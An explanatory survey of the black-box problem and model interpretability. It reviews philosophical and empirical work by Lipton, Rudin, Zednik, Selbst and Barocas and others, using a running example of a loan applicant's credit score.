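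Locked and complex systems can both cause the black-box problem, but they don't always. Guidotti and colleagues give the example of a program that detects cats in pictures. If nothing important depends on the answer, nobody needs to understand the program. Scientists may even choose to treat a model as a black box to ignore details irrelevant to their purpose.

Wadden (2021) says in *Demystifying a part of the Wild West of healthcare AI* that the lack of an agreed definition of the black-box problem in medicine can harm patients. Wadden's proposed definition, which Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) quote in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, is that the problem occurs whenever the reasons for an AI system's decision are "not currently understandable" to the patient or the people providing care, because they cannot understand the system itself. The word "currently" means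 that the problem can end, for instance when researchers find a way to explain the system.

Secrecy alone does not create a black-box problem, because the system itself must be the obstacle to understanding. If the definition is applied to lending, with loan applicants in place of patients and bank staff in place of carers, it excludes a hidden card with a three-term formula, since anyone who saw the card could follow it. A neural network might create a black-box problem, but it is less clear whether it does so if the staff understand the network and Ana does not. The full definition says that the system is not understandable to "either of these agents", which suggests that one person's understanding is enough to avoid the problem. Yet Wadden describes the definition as centred on the patient's understanding, which a doctor's understanding alone would not provide.

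### Technical tasks and ethical risks

Hatherley and colleagues divide the black-box problem into a technical aspect and an ethical one. The technical aspect consists of the computational work needed to open the box, for which they use four problems that Guidotti and colleagues had identified. Suppose that Ana's bank replaces its card with a neural network that uses the same three facts about her. The bank's analysts could then face any of these tasks:

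- *Model explanation* is an account of the network's logic as a whole. The analysts might produce a short scorecard that imitates its decisions on all applicants.
- *Outcome explanation* gives the reasons for a single output, such as the refusal of Ana's application.
- *Model inspection* reveals a particular property of the network. A graph could show how its estimate changes with months at an address while income and missed payments stay the same.
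- *Transparent box design* means building a model that people can follow from the start and that predicts about as well as the network.

The last task differs from the others because it removes the black box. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) separates explanation by design from explanation of an existing black box. Analysts judge the imitation scorecard by how closely it matches the network. If the two agree on 94 of 100 applicants, the scorecard's fidelity is 94%, even if the network is often wrong about who will repay. The analysts would have to judge a transparent replacement by comparing its predictions with whether borrowers repaid.

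Hatherley and colleagues explain the ethical aspect using three problems distinguished by the philosopher Krishnan. Clinicians who cannot follow how a system reaches its advice may lack justification for accepting it, may fail to notice that the system discriminates, and may have no rational way to decide what to do when the advice conflicts with their own judgment. A loan officer could face the same difficulties. If the officer thinks Ana is a good risk and the network classifies her as a bad one, the officer can't tell whether the classification reflects something important or is a mistake.

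Hatherley and colleagues reject what they call the "silver bullet" thesis, which holds that the black-box problem is a single problem with a single solution. They argue that people can deal with the ethical problems without solving the technical ones. For example, information about how reliable a system is, and on which cases, can help a doctor decide when to override it. Technical openness can also leave an ethical problem unsolved. In the 1970s and 1980s, a London medical school screened applicants with a program that was given no information about ethnicity but inferred it from surnames and places of birth. The program lowered the chances of women and ethnic minorities. Guidotti and colleagues cite the case to show that automated discrimination doesn't require a black box.

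### What, why, how and where

Zednik also thinks that different people need different solutions, and uses the questions they ask to work out which. Zednik starts from Humphreys's point that opacity is relative to a person. If so, a remedy has to supply the facts that this person needs. To sort those facts, Zednik uses the three levels David Marr set out in 1982, at which scientists can explain a system that processes information, such as human vision or a supermarket cash register.

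At the *computational* level, people ask what the system does and why. A what-question is about which outputs follow from which inputs, a mapping Zednik calls *f*. At Ana's bank, *f* maps the numbers 30, 24 and 1 to 52. A why-question is about whether this mapping corresponds to a regularity in the world, which Zednik calls *f′*. For the bank, *f′* would be a real pattern linking borrowers' incomes, addresses and missed payments with repayment. To answer the why-question, someone has to find such a pattern and show that *f* corresponds to it.

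An operator could know what a system does and still be wrong about why it does it. In a well-known story, a network learned to distinguish photographs of enemy tanks from those of friendly ones, but only because the enemy tanks had been photographed under cloud and the friendly ones in sunshine. Guidotti and colleagues tell this story as fact, while Zednik considers it probably apocryphal.

How-questions belong to Marr's *algorithmic* level and concern the steps between input and output. Where-questions belong to the *implementational* level and concern the physical parts that carry out those steps. Zednik matches the questions to the roles around a loan-scoring system as follows.

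| Question | Who mainly asks it | What it means for the bank's system |
|---|---|---|
| What? | Operators | Which entries produce which score |
| Why? | Executors, examiners, decision subjects and data subjects | Which facts about borrowers the score reflects, and whether they indicate risk |
| How? | Creators | Which intermediate steps lead from an application to a score |
| Where? | Creators, and sometimes examiners or the people whose data it holds | Which machine processes the data, and in which country |

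Most of the people in the table need to examine the borrowers whose behaviour the system is supposed to track, rather than the system's inner workings. Creators need to look inside the system because they may have to change how it works. They could read the card's steps, but they would learn little from a network's list of weights, so Zednik suggests looking for the categories the network has learned. A lending network might combine many facts into a category like "foolhardy" and apply it to an applicant who once fell for a Ponzi scheme but would seem unremarkable to a bank employee.

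Researchers use different techniques to answer different questions. A heatmap marks the parts of an input that contributed most to an output. If the marked pixels in a picture of a handwritten 2 look like a 2, the map helps answer both the what-question and the why-question. It is less helpful if the marked parts don't resemble anything recognisable.

Two studies address how-questions. Bau and colleagues (2018) examined a network that generates pictures of churches. They identified the units that produced trees and switched them off, which removed the trees without otherwise changing the quality of the pictures. Hupkes and colleagues (2018) investigated how networks work out sums with nested brackets, such as 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7). After reading the 3, a network that solves the inner bracket first should hold the value −1, while one that keeps a running total and adjusts the signs should hold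 5 − 2 + 3 = 6. The researchers trained a second network to read such values from the first one's internal activity, and the results fitted the running total better. They learned something about the procedure but, unlike in the tree experiment, found no obvious way to change it.

The framework explains why a printout of a network's weights would be useless to Ana. But it assigns questions to roles too neatly. If the missed payment on her file belongs to somebody else, Ana first needs to learn what the bank entered about her, which is an operator's question. An answer to a why-question can also leave applicants unsatisfied. If sock colour really did predict default, a model that used it would track a regularity in the world, which would meet Zednik's test, but most applicants would still want to know how sock colour is connected to repaying a loan.

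### Whether the problem is real

In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan (2020) challenges the widespread belief that there is an important black-box problem. One of Krishnan's arguments is that "interpretability" and related words have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms. Without an adequate account of the concept, nobody can say whether a technical property, such as having few rules, makes a model interpretable.

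*Philosophy of science at sea* (2022) gives a more hopeful view of the vocabulary, because computer scientists explain interpretability in terms of understanding and explanation, and philosophers can help clarify both. Søgaard's definitions of inference-opacity and training-opacity are some progress. They are exact enough to test against small models, although they leave open what counts as being able to say why a network gives an answer. Some understanding may be missing even when the vocabulary is imprecise, so it is worth stating which kind.

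Krishnan's other argument is harder to answer. People usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justified decisions or freedom from discrimination, and there may be other ways to get these. Calling the problem one of interpretability therefore treats "one possible solution as the problem itself". To find out whether a lender discriminates, for example, an examiner could compare its decisions on different groups without knowing how its algorithm works.

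Ana could also get much of what she wants without anyone understanding the model. A list of the facts the bank used would reveal a wrongly recorded missed payment. The clerk could rerun her application with different incomes and tell her that 34,000 would have been enough. But Ana might want to object to the rule itself, perhaps because she moved recently to care for a relative and the bank counts short stays against people. She would then need to know something about the rule, so interpretability, though still a means to an end, would be hard to replace.

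*The Allure of Simplicity* (2023) argues that opacity in medical systems is a problem to the extent that it may undermine two goals: ensuring that a model works beyond the cases it was built on, and helping clinicians and machines make good decisions together.

Longo and Kudina object to the political use of the metaphor. They argue that people who search a system's code for its political meaning make a category mistake, like a visitor who tours Oxford's colleges and libraries and then asks to see the university. Longo and Kudina think political understanding is knowing how to judge, contest and repurpose what a system does. The Uber drivers have some of this understanding. Still, knowing that Ana lost 20 points for a missed payment would help anyone contesting the deduction.

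### Reliability in place of understanding

Durán and Jongsma accept that black boxes are opaque but deny that this makes their results untrustworthy. They first question whether transparency would help. Suppose an algorithm A diagnoses skin cancer and a second program P displays how A relates the size, shape and colour of a mole to its diagnosis. A doctor who relies on P needs reason to think it represents A correctly, because P might leave out variables that matter. If the doctor needs a third program to make P transparent, the same problem arises for that program.

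This regress threatens explanations that a separate program produces, but not models like Ana's card, which people can read without one. Durán and Jongsma suspect that insisting on such models would defeat the purpose of using AI, but that is a claim about performance and needs evidence from each field. The regress may not defeat explanations from a separate program either, because analysts could test how often P correctly predicts A's behaviour. A good record would be the same kind of reason to trust P that Durán and Jongsma accept for trusting A.

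Their alternative is computational reliabilism, which asks for a reliable process rather than an understood one. In the version they quote, the probability that the next results will be trustworthy is higher if the process is reliable than if an unreliable process produced the earlier results by luck. A string of good results is therefore not enough, because it could be luck. Durán and Jongsma adopt four indicators of reliability from Durán and Formanek:

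- *Verification and validation* compare the system's results with known solutions and with data from the world.
- *Robustness analysis* checks whether a result depends on an accident of how the modellers built the system.
- *A history of implementations* records where similar methods have succeeded and failed.
- *Expert knowledge* covers the judgement of specialists who assess the system and its results.

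If a program that calculates chemotherapy doses does well on these indicators, medical staff can justifiably believe that its doses are right. Durán and Jongsma don't think this alone justifies giving the treatment. Suppose a reliable system predicts that a premature baby is at increased risk of sepsis. One doctor might give antibiotics at once, while another might wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both put safety first and believe the prediction, but they disagree about what to do. Durán and Jongsma also reject the claim that doctors can't be responsible for decisions based on systems they don't understand. Doctors are already responsible for how they use MRI scanners, though few of them could fully explain how the scanners work.

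Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, reply that the line between believing and acting is often blurred. A system that recommends a course of chemotherapy may have a value judgment about pain and length of life built into it, and a patient who cannot inspect the system may never discover that this judgment conflicts with their own priorities. They add that people tend to trust automated advice too much, and that transparency might offer some protection against this. They also find Durán and Jongsma inconsistent, because the two present reliabilism as a theory that does not require transparency but elsewhere describe transparency as "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing reliability.

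Another objection is that what a system has learned can stop being true. Véliz and colleagues imagine a system that correctly learns to flag possible severe cancer in patients who live near a toxic factory. If the factory closes five years later and the extra risk disappears, the system may keep flagging people from that area, and some of them will have unnecessary operations. The error will be hard to notice, because a patient who recovers from needless surgery looks like one who was treated successfully. Véliz and colleagues believe that only randomised controlled trials would expose it.

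In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), Durán and Jongsma stress that their list of indicators can be extended and that different indicators can support different degrees of trust. They accept, for example, adding a measure of how uncertain a system is about each result. They also want doctors to understand the input data and judge whether an output is reasonable. These changes make the theory more demanding, but Durán and Jongsma do not specifically answer the factory case. A defender of the theory could require regular testing on new patients, but this would help only if the tests could detect overtreatment.

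*The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* argues that preferring highly accurate black boxes to less accurate but more interpretable systems may harm patients. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* is more favourable to relying on methods that people do not understand, but argues that astronomers should trust an opaque learned method only where other methods provide independent checks on its results. Where such checks exist, the paper sees little need to make the method interpretable. However, the checks must cover the whole chain of reasoning, because a network that learns from simulations of hot plasma around a black hole can inherit errors from those simulations, and experts may not fully understand the simulations either.

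Independent checks are hard to obtain in lending. Ana's bank can see whether the applicants it accepted repaid their loans, but it never learns whether those it refused would have. Its model could be very accurate for applicants who score 60 or more and wrong about most of those who score 52. The bank could find out by lending to a random selection of applicants below the threshold, much as Véliz and colleagues recommend trials in medicine, but it would bear the losses if the model was right.

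## What makes a model interpretable?

Before Krishnan complained that "interpretability" has no precise meaning, Lipton (2016) had observed in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that computer scientists often called models interpretable without defining the word. Lipton concluded that the word covers several different ideas, and separated people's reasons for wanting an interpretable model from the properties that might make a model interpretable.

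### Why people ask for it

Engineers usually judge a model by comparing its predictions with known outcomes on cases they held back from training. Someone who also wants the model to be interpretable must care about something that this comparison misses. Lipton finds five such aims in the literature:

- *Trust.* If trust only means confidence that a model predicts well, a good test record is enough. But a bank may also care about which cases the model gets wrong. If it fails only where loan officers fail too, the bank loses nothing by handing decisions over to it.
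- *Causality.* Researchers hope that a model will hint at causes, which they can then test by experiment. The −20 in Ana's formula records an association between missed payments and default, and does not show that one leads to the other.
- *Transferability.* A model may fail when conditions change or when people react to it. FICO, an American credit-scoring company, chose a simple type of model partly for its interpretability. Borrowers can improve their scores by requesting higher credit limits and spending no more than before, which does nothing for their ability to repay.
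- *Informativeness.* A student who asks an adviser where to submit a paper learns little from the bare name of a conference. A loan officer likewise learns more from 60 + 12 − 20 than from 52.
- *Fair and ethical decisions.* Accuracy figures do not reveal discrimination, so people ask to see the model. Seeing it may not be enough, since accurate and interpretable credit models can still score groups differently, as *findr* (2026) points out.

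### Three tests of transparency

Lipton uses "transparency" to mean an understanding of how a model works, which is more than access to it, and proposes three tests.

A model is *simulatable* if a person can take the inputs and parameters and work through every step to the output in reasonable time. Ana's formula easily qualifies. If a lender used the same kind of weighted sum with 5,000 features, the method would be no harder to understand, but at ten seconds per feature a clerk would need almost 14 hours to score one applicant. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective. Whether a model qualifies also depends on whether the person has to understand the whole model or only follow one calculation. A decision tree with a million endpoints may require only 20 yes-or-no questions per applicant, so a clerk could trace a single decision in minutes without understanding the whole tree.

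A model is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Ana's formula meets this test too, but the 5,000-feature model meets it only if all its features mean something to the reader, which is unlikely if analysts built many of them by combining others. Even a weight on a familiar feature can mislead, because it depends on which other features the model includes. In Lipton's example, a model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or negative weight, depending on whether it also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Without those features, vaccination could look dangerous because vulnerable people get vaccinated more often.

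*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the learning procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will arrive at a single best set of weights, even on data not yet collected. This holds for 5,000 features as well as for three, provided that none merely duplicates others. There is no such guarantee for deep neural networks, which have many layers. Algorithmic transparency differs from Søgaard's training-opacity, which concerns how particular data led to particular weights.

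Lipton concludes that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not inherently interpretable. A neural network with three inputs, two hidden neurons and one output has only 11 parameters, and anyone with a calculator could work through it much faster than through a linear model with 5,000 features. Linear models also often need heavily engineered features to predict as well as deep networks, which can use raw data. Someone who chooses a linear model may therefore gain algorithmic transparency but lose decomposability.

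Researchers still tend to classify models by type. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) assign each method they compare to one of Lipton's tests, placing linear models under decomposability and decision trees under simulatability. These labels suit small models, but Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues (2024) observe in *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* that linear models and trees become less interpretable as the data grow more complex.

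*Post-hoc interpretation* is an alternative to all three tests. It provides information about a trained model, such as a sentence, a picture or a list of similar past cases, without necessarily showing how the model works. According to Lipton, people are interpretable only in this sense, because they can give reasons for their decisions but nobody can inspect how their brains work. Post-hoc methods let engineers keep an accurate but opaque model, but the explanations can be plausible and misleading. Lipton compares such explanations to admissions officers' appeals to "leadership" or "originality" that disguise discrimination.

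### Interpretable models and explained models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls a model interpretable if its designers have restricted its form so that it is useful to someone or consistent with what is known about the subject. A bank, for example, might limit the number of features or require that a higher income never lowers a score. Rudin offers no general definition because what makes a model interpretable varies from field to field. Rudin does not count post-hoc methods as interpretability. An *explained* model is a black box accompanied by a second model that imitates it.

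Rudin argues that such explanations "must be wrong". If the second model matched the first perfectly, the bank could discard the first and use the second. If the bank keeps both, the two must therefore differ for some applicants. If they agree on 90% of applicants, the explanation is wrong for the other 10%.

The bank could find those applicants by running both models, but two models can produce the same output for different reasons. Rudin describes a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal record. Both are correlated with race in the data, so a second model could imitate the predictions by using race, which the original model does not use. Still, not every incomplete explanation is wrong. "The missed payment lowered your score by 20 points" is true, even though it leaves out most of Ana's formula.

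Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, start from the philosophy of science and reach nearly the opposite view. They argue that no amount of complexity makes a neural network unexplainable. For example, to explain how a network classifies breast tissue in a mammogram, someone could list every weight and connection, the numbers that encode the image, and the rule for choosing the most probable category. The classification follows from this list by deduction, even if the deduction takes millions of steps. But complexity can prevent understanding, which depends partly on the person.

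Erasmus and colleagues therefore define interpretation as something people do to an explanation in order to produce a more understandable one. They can do this in several ways:

- *Localising* it means covering fewer cases. If a network has learned to strip the minus sign from any number, the rule "the output equals the input" explains its behaviour on positive numbers.
- *Approximating* it means replacing the network with a simpler function that gives similar outputs.
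- Finding an *isomorphic* explanation means restating the same thing in a more familiar form, much as a translation helps someone who cannot read the original.

The last of these contradicts Rudin's argument, because a perfectly faithful explanation could be worth having if people understood it better than the original model. Rudin could reply that the bank should then use the explanation as its model. Such explanations may be rare in practice because, as Erasmus and colleagues acknowledge, decision trees that closely imitate useful networks tend to be very large.

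The three accounts give different verdicts on the same systems.

| System | Lipton | Rudin | Erasmus and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's formula | Transparent on all three tests | Interpretable | Has an explanation that most people can already understand |
| Weighted sum of 5,000 features | Algorithmically transparent but not simulatable | Simple in form, but far too long for people to take in | Explainable, and interpretable if someone can make the explanation easier |
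| Neural network with a short scorecard that imitates it | Not transparent, but open to post-hoc interpretation | An explained black box | Interpretable by approximation |

If a bank promised its customers an interpretable model and then installed the network with its scorecard, it would have kept its promise under Erasmus and colleagues' definition but not under Rudin's.

### Experiments with people

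Whether people understand a model is partly an empirical question. For *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 participants recruited online. Because they think interpretability cannot be measured directly, they varied two things that designers expect to improve it, the number of features and the visibility of the weights, and recorded what people did.

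Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model that used either two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight. Half of each group could see the model's weights. The two models were almost equally accurate, and their rounded predictions were the same for nearly every apartment, so differences in participants' behaviour had to come from the presentation.

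In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. The researchers calculated two quantities for each apartment:

simulation error = | model's prediction − participant's guess of that prediction |

deviation = | model's prediction − participant's own estimate of the price |

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model had the lowest simulation error, as the researchers had expected. But they did not follow its predictions more closely than people who used the eight-feature model with its weights hidden. They would have done better to follow the model on typical apartments, where it was more accurate than the average participant.

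The researchers used the last apartment to test whether participants would notice a serious mistake by the model. The apartment had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The two-feature model adds $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, and ignores the number of bedrooms. It values this apartment $638,000 higher than one with one bathroom and 788 square feet (2 × $350,000 − 62 × $1,000). Participants who could see the weights stayed closer to the inflated prediction than those who could not. The researchers then varied the set-up to find out why.

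| Experiment | Participants | Set-up | Effect of visible weights on correcting the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | People corrected it less |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical US levels | People corrected it less |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before they met the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half the participants got a warning that the apartment was unusual | People corrected it less without the warning; no significant difference with it |

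The third experiment also measured how far people moved towards the model's advice:

weight of advice = | final estimate − first estimate | ÷ | model's prediction − first estimate |

Someone who first estimates $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has a weight of advice of 200,000 ÷ 400,000 = 0.5. Weight of advice also did not differ significantly between the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one.

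Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the visible weights overloaded people with information, so that they overlooked the odd combination of rooms, and the effect of the warning supports this. In the first two experiments, participants who saw the weights of the eight-feature model did worst both at guessing its predictions and at estimating prices, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. The model's weight for the total number of rooms was negative, to offset a correlation with bedrooms, and participants may have taken this for an error.

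The participants were members of the public who each used the model on at most 22 apartments. Loan officers who use one scorecard every day might learn where it fails. But the experiments undermine the assumption that people who can see how a model works will catch its mistakes.

Later studies have also found small or uneven benefits. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), people forecast demand for rental bikes with a transparent or a black-box model. Their average error was 108.75 with the transparent model and 115.90 with the black-box model, a difference that was not statistically significant. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an earlier study of 100 people in which longer explanations slowed participants down and left them less satisfied.

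*Rules or Weights?* (2026) gave 340 participants a model's weights, its rules or a mixture of both. Participants were better at predicting an output than at working out what would change it. Ana would face the harder task if she wanted to know how to get a loan. She can predict her score just by doing the sum, but to find a way to reach 60, she has to work backwards from the missing 8 points to a change that would supply them, such as another 16 months at her address.

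Spotting a single strange case is also easier than learning where a model goes wrong in general. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) tests whether people can learn this by giving them a model that makes systematic errors on certain kinds of input. They can outperform the model only if they recognise the pattern in its errors.

### The pneumonia model

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed their test by looking at the model's weights. They saw the large weight on bathrooms and worked out which apartments the model would misprice. The weights that distracted the participants were useful to people who had time to look for failures in advance.

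In the standard medical example, which Lipton describes, Caruana and colleagues (2015) trained a model to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The model gave patients with asthma a lower risk than others. In the records, these patients did die less often, because doctors treated them more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, patients with asthma would have received less of the treatment that had kept them alive.

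Ordinary testing would miss this problem. In a hypothetical hospital, 15% of patients with asthma would die under ordinary care, but only 5% die under the intensive care they receive, compared with 10% of other patients. The hospital's records contain only the 5%, so the model's prediction of 5% will prove correct when engineers test it on further records from the same hospital. The error appears only if the hospital acts on the prediction and gives patients with asthma ordinary care.

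When a model lists how much each condition contributes to the predicted risk, a doctor can see that asthma lowers it and recognise that this makes no medical sense as a guide to treatment. This requires decomposability more than simulatability, because the doctor has to understand the entry for asthma but does not have to calculate a patient's total. It also requires medical knowledge, because the model does not include the aggressive treatment. A reader without that knowledge might conclude that asthma protects people from pneumonia.

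### The cost in accuracy

Many researchers believe that interpretable models predict less well than opaque ones. Ciatto and colleagues report that some experts have observed this trade-off. Rudin calls it a myth that the trade-off is necessary, and criticises a well-known chart of it from the US defence research agency DARPA because no data lies behind it. Rudin's claim mainly concerns tables of meaningful features, such as loan applications. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. The team made larger gains when they could interpret the results, notice faults in the data and correct them.

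Many different models can fit the same data about equally well, which is one reason to expect that a readable model can compete with an opaque one. The two apartment models are an example, though the researchers built them to be similar. Each accounted for 82% of the variation in prices, one with eight features and the other with two. If a bank can choose from many sufficiently accurate models, some of them may be short. Finding a short one takes effort, and Billa and colleagues report that methods designed to produce sparse models take significantly longer to train.

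Short models also leave less room for clerical mistakes. Rudin notes that COMPAS requires more than 130 entries per person. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, independently of one another, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error, compared with 3% of forms with three entries, like Ana's.

Evidence from lending depends on which readable model researchers choose for comparison. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a 2015 benchmark of 41 methods in which combinations of many models beat logistic regression, the usual basis of scorecards, by 3 to 5 points of AUC. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen good borrower above a randomly chosen bad one, so the gain is 3 to 5 more correct rankings in every 100 pairs. Regulated lenders still use logistic regression as their standard method.

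An *additive model* is more flexible than logistic regression but remains readable. It replaces each weight with a curve and adds up the results, so an extra 1,000 of income might count for a lot at low incomes and for little at high ones. *Beyond Interaction Scores* (2026) found that a black box performed no better than an additive model on two credit datasets. One, HELOC, consists of home-equity loan records that FICO released for a 2018 contest in explaining credit models.

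Additive models lose accuracy mainly when features interact, for example if a missed payment is more predictive for poor applicants than for rich ones. *Beyond Interaction Scores* looked for such pairs of features and kept only two in the HELOC data, and adding them did not improve the predictions. On other data, a black box can predict better. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.917 for a black box and 0.900 for an additive model.

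The gap has widened since Rudin wrote, because black boxes have improved. *Tabular foundation models* are large neural networks trained in advance on huge numbers of tables, often artificial ones, and then applied to a new table without retraining. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the rankings at the end of October 2026 on TabArena, a public benchmark with 51 data sets from many fields. TabArena uses Elo ratings, as in chess, where a higher rating means more wins in direct comparisons.

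| Method | Type | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | Tabular foundation model | 1,957 |
| LightGBM | Large collection of decision trees | 1,411 |
| Explainable Boosting Machine | Additive model | 1,254 |
| Linear model | Weighted sum | 988 |

The lower three ratings belong to versions that combine several models, which makes them harder to interpret. A single Explainable Boosting Machine scores 1,220 at best. On the first leaderboard, in *TabArena* (2025), LightGBM was 37 points behind the leader, compared with 546 in October 2026. Elo ratings reflect how often a model wins, not by how much, and few of the data sets may resemble a bank's. Still, anyone who cites Rudin's argument today has to consider competing models that did not exist in 2018.

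In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) try to make the new models easier to inspect by replacing the last step of the network so that every prediction is a weighted average of past outcomes. If Ana's prediction drew on three earlier borrowers with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the second had defaulted, her estimated chance of repaying would be 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, or 70%. Across 55 data sets, the altered models predicted about as well as existing ones. A loan officer could look up the three borrowers and judge whether they resemble Ana, but the network that sets the weights would be as hard to follow as before.

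## What is inscrutability, and how does it differ from being nonintuitive?

Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, call a model inscrutable when its rules are "so complex, numerous, and interdependent that they defy practical inspection and resist comprehension". They call it nonintuitive when people can read its rules but cannot make sense of them. In their view, these properties set machine learning apart from other ways of making decisions, and earlier writers often confused the two. They treat secrecy and the need for technical training as separate problems, which also arise without machine learning.

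### Four sources of complexity

Selbst and Barocas relate a model's complexity to four mathematical properties. Small changes to Ana's formula, which gave her 60 + 12 − 20 = 52 points, show how each one matters.

- *Linearity* means that the output changes at a steady rate as an input changes. In Ana's formula, every missed payment costs 20 points. If each further missed payment cost twice as much as the one before, the total deduction for m missed payments would be 20 × (2^m − 1). Ana would still score 52, but a person with six missed payments would lose 1,260 points instead of 120, which few people would guess.
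- *Monotonicity* means that as an input rises, the output only ever rises or only ever falls. Suppose the bank replaced 0.5 × months with 0.5 × |months − 12|. An applicant's points would fall during the first year at an address and rise afterwards. After 24 months, Ana would get 6 points, the same as someone who moved in yesterday.
- *Continuity* means that the output has no sudden jumps. If the bank added a bonus of 15 points at 25 months, Ana's score would leap from 52 to 67.5 in a single month, and she would get the loan. Under the existing formula, she has to wait 16 months.
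- *Dimensionality* is the number of variables. People can draw a graph of a score that depends on two features, but Ana's three features already need a fourth dimension. The number of possible interactions also grows quickly. Three features form 3 pairs that could interact, while 100 features form 4,950.

Lenders have used rules like these. Selbst and Barocas cite a scoring system, described by the legal scholar Winnie Taylor in 1980, that gave 39 points to applicants who had lived at their address for less than six months. The award fell to 30 points after six months and 27 after a year and a half, and returned to 39 only after seven and a half years. On that scale, Ana could gain 12 points by moving house. Selbst and Barocas add that modern credit models appear simpler, probably because US law requires lenders to give reasons for refusals.

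A clerk could learn any of the first three changes to Ana's formula in a few minutes. This agrees with Søgaard's verdict that nonlinearity alone does not make a model opaque, and it suggests that the number of variables and interactions does most of the damage. (Søgaard's "continuity" is a different property, the use of values on a continuous scale.)

### When simulation fails

According to Selbst and Barocas, all four properties affect people's ability to work out in their heads what a model would do. They borrow Lipton's idea of simulatability and call a model inscrutable when it is too complex for people to simulate. They admit that this is a "remarkably flat and functional definition of understanding", because a person could predict every output of a model without knowing why it behaves as it does. But they think this definition is a minimum requirement for any richer one. It also lets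 them treat the reasons behind a rule separately.

Someone who can simulate a model completely can work out the right output for any set of inputs, while someone who can simulate it partially knows only how certain inputs affect the output. Selbst and Barocas do not say whether a model is inscrutable as soon as people cannot simulate it completely, or only when they cannot simulate it even partially. The difference matters for a model that is a weighted sum of 5,000 features. Nobody could add up the sum in their head, but anyone who looked up the weight for missed payments could say what one more would do to the score.

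They also concede that inscrutability covers more than a person's inability to simulate a model. A model may use features or operations that people can't readily interpret, like the hidden layer of Burrell's handwriting network. They set this problem aside because experts in fields such as credit usually craft the features by hand, as with "length of employment". That assumption is weaker when a lender uses a neural network, because its inner layers combine the handmade features into new ones.

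### A rule without a reason

Suppose Ana's bank throws away its formula and prints a new rule on the card:

- If the applicant's phone battery is at 40% or more, lend.
- Otherwise, refuse.

The bank refuses Ana a loan because her phone battery is at 31%. She can apply the rule without arithmetic, and she knows that charging her phone would get her the loan. Suppose also that the rule predicted very well who repaid in the bank's records. She still has no idea why a battery at 31% should make her a bad risk, and the bank may not know either. A clearer description of the rule would not help her, because she already understands the rule and lacks an explanation of why it is what it is.

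Selbst and Barocas call such a rule *nonintuitive*, meaning that people cannot tell a sensible story that explains the statistical pattern behind it. They avoid the more familiar words *unintuitive* and *counterintuitive*. An unintuitive result is unexpected but easy to understand once somebody explains it, and a counterintuitive result is the opposite of what people would expect. They use "nonintuitive" for something that people cannot reason about intuitively at all.

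Real lending decisions illustrate the difference. Fortune (2015) described an app from InVenture, which lent to people in Africa who had no credit scores. People who made more calls at night might count as better risks. This is unintuitive, but it makes sense once one learns that calls were cheaper at night, so these callers may have been careful with money. Visits to gambling sites could also count in an applicant's favour, which is counterintuitive. The explanation given was that gamblers had shown an ability to pay debts.

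Battery level is harder to classify. InVenture treated a low battery as a possible sign of risk, and Lenddo, a Singapore company that scored loan applicants for banks, studied how an applicant's battery level changed over time. Its founder told CNNMoney (2016) that this could indicate how consistent people were and how much they planned ahead. But he also said that extremely well-maintained phones counted against applicants, because the algorithm "looks poorly upon someone who is too robotic". If a neglected phone can be explained as poor planning and a well-kept one as robotic behavior, people can find an explanation for almost any pattern in the data. Whether a rule counts as nonintuitive therefore depends partly on how easily a person is satisfied by an explanation.

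### From description to justification

Many people want to read a model's rules to judge whether the rules are acceptable. Selbst and Barocas argue that a description of the rules cannot settle this by itself. Readers compare each rule with what they already know about the world, and accept it if it fits or reject it if it clashes. They therefore rely on intuition to judge the rules, usually without anyone acknowledging it.

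This works well in the commonly cited cases. Doctors who saw that a model linked asthma to a lower risk of dying from pneumonia knew at once that something was wrong. Researchers who found that a network distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background knew that the snow was not part of the animal, and could guess that the wolf photographs came from snowy places. But if the pneumonia model had given weight to skin cancer instead of asthma, a doctor would have had no obvious grounds for calling that a mistake, and no explanation to support it either.

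Intuition can also mislead. While writing about the wolves, Selbst and Barocas disagreed about which animal had appeared in the snow and had to look it up. They concluded that the story would have been just as convincing with the animals swapped. Machine learning is most useful for finding real patterns that nobody would have imagined, and intuition helps least with those.

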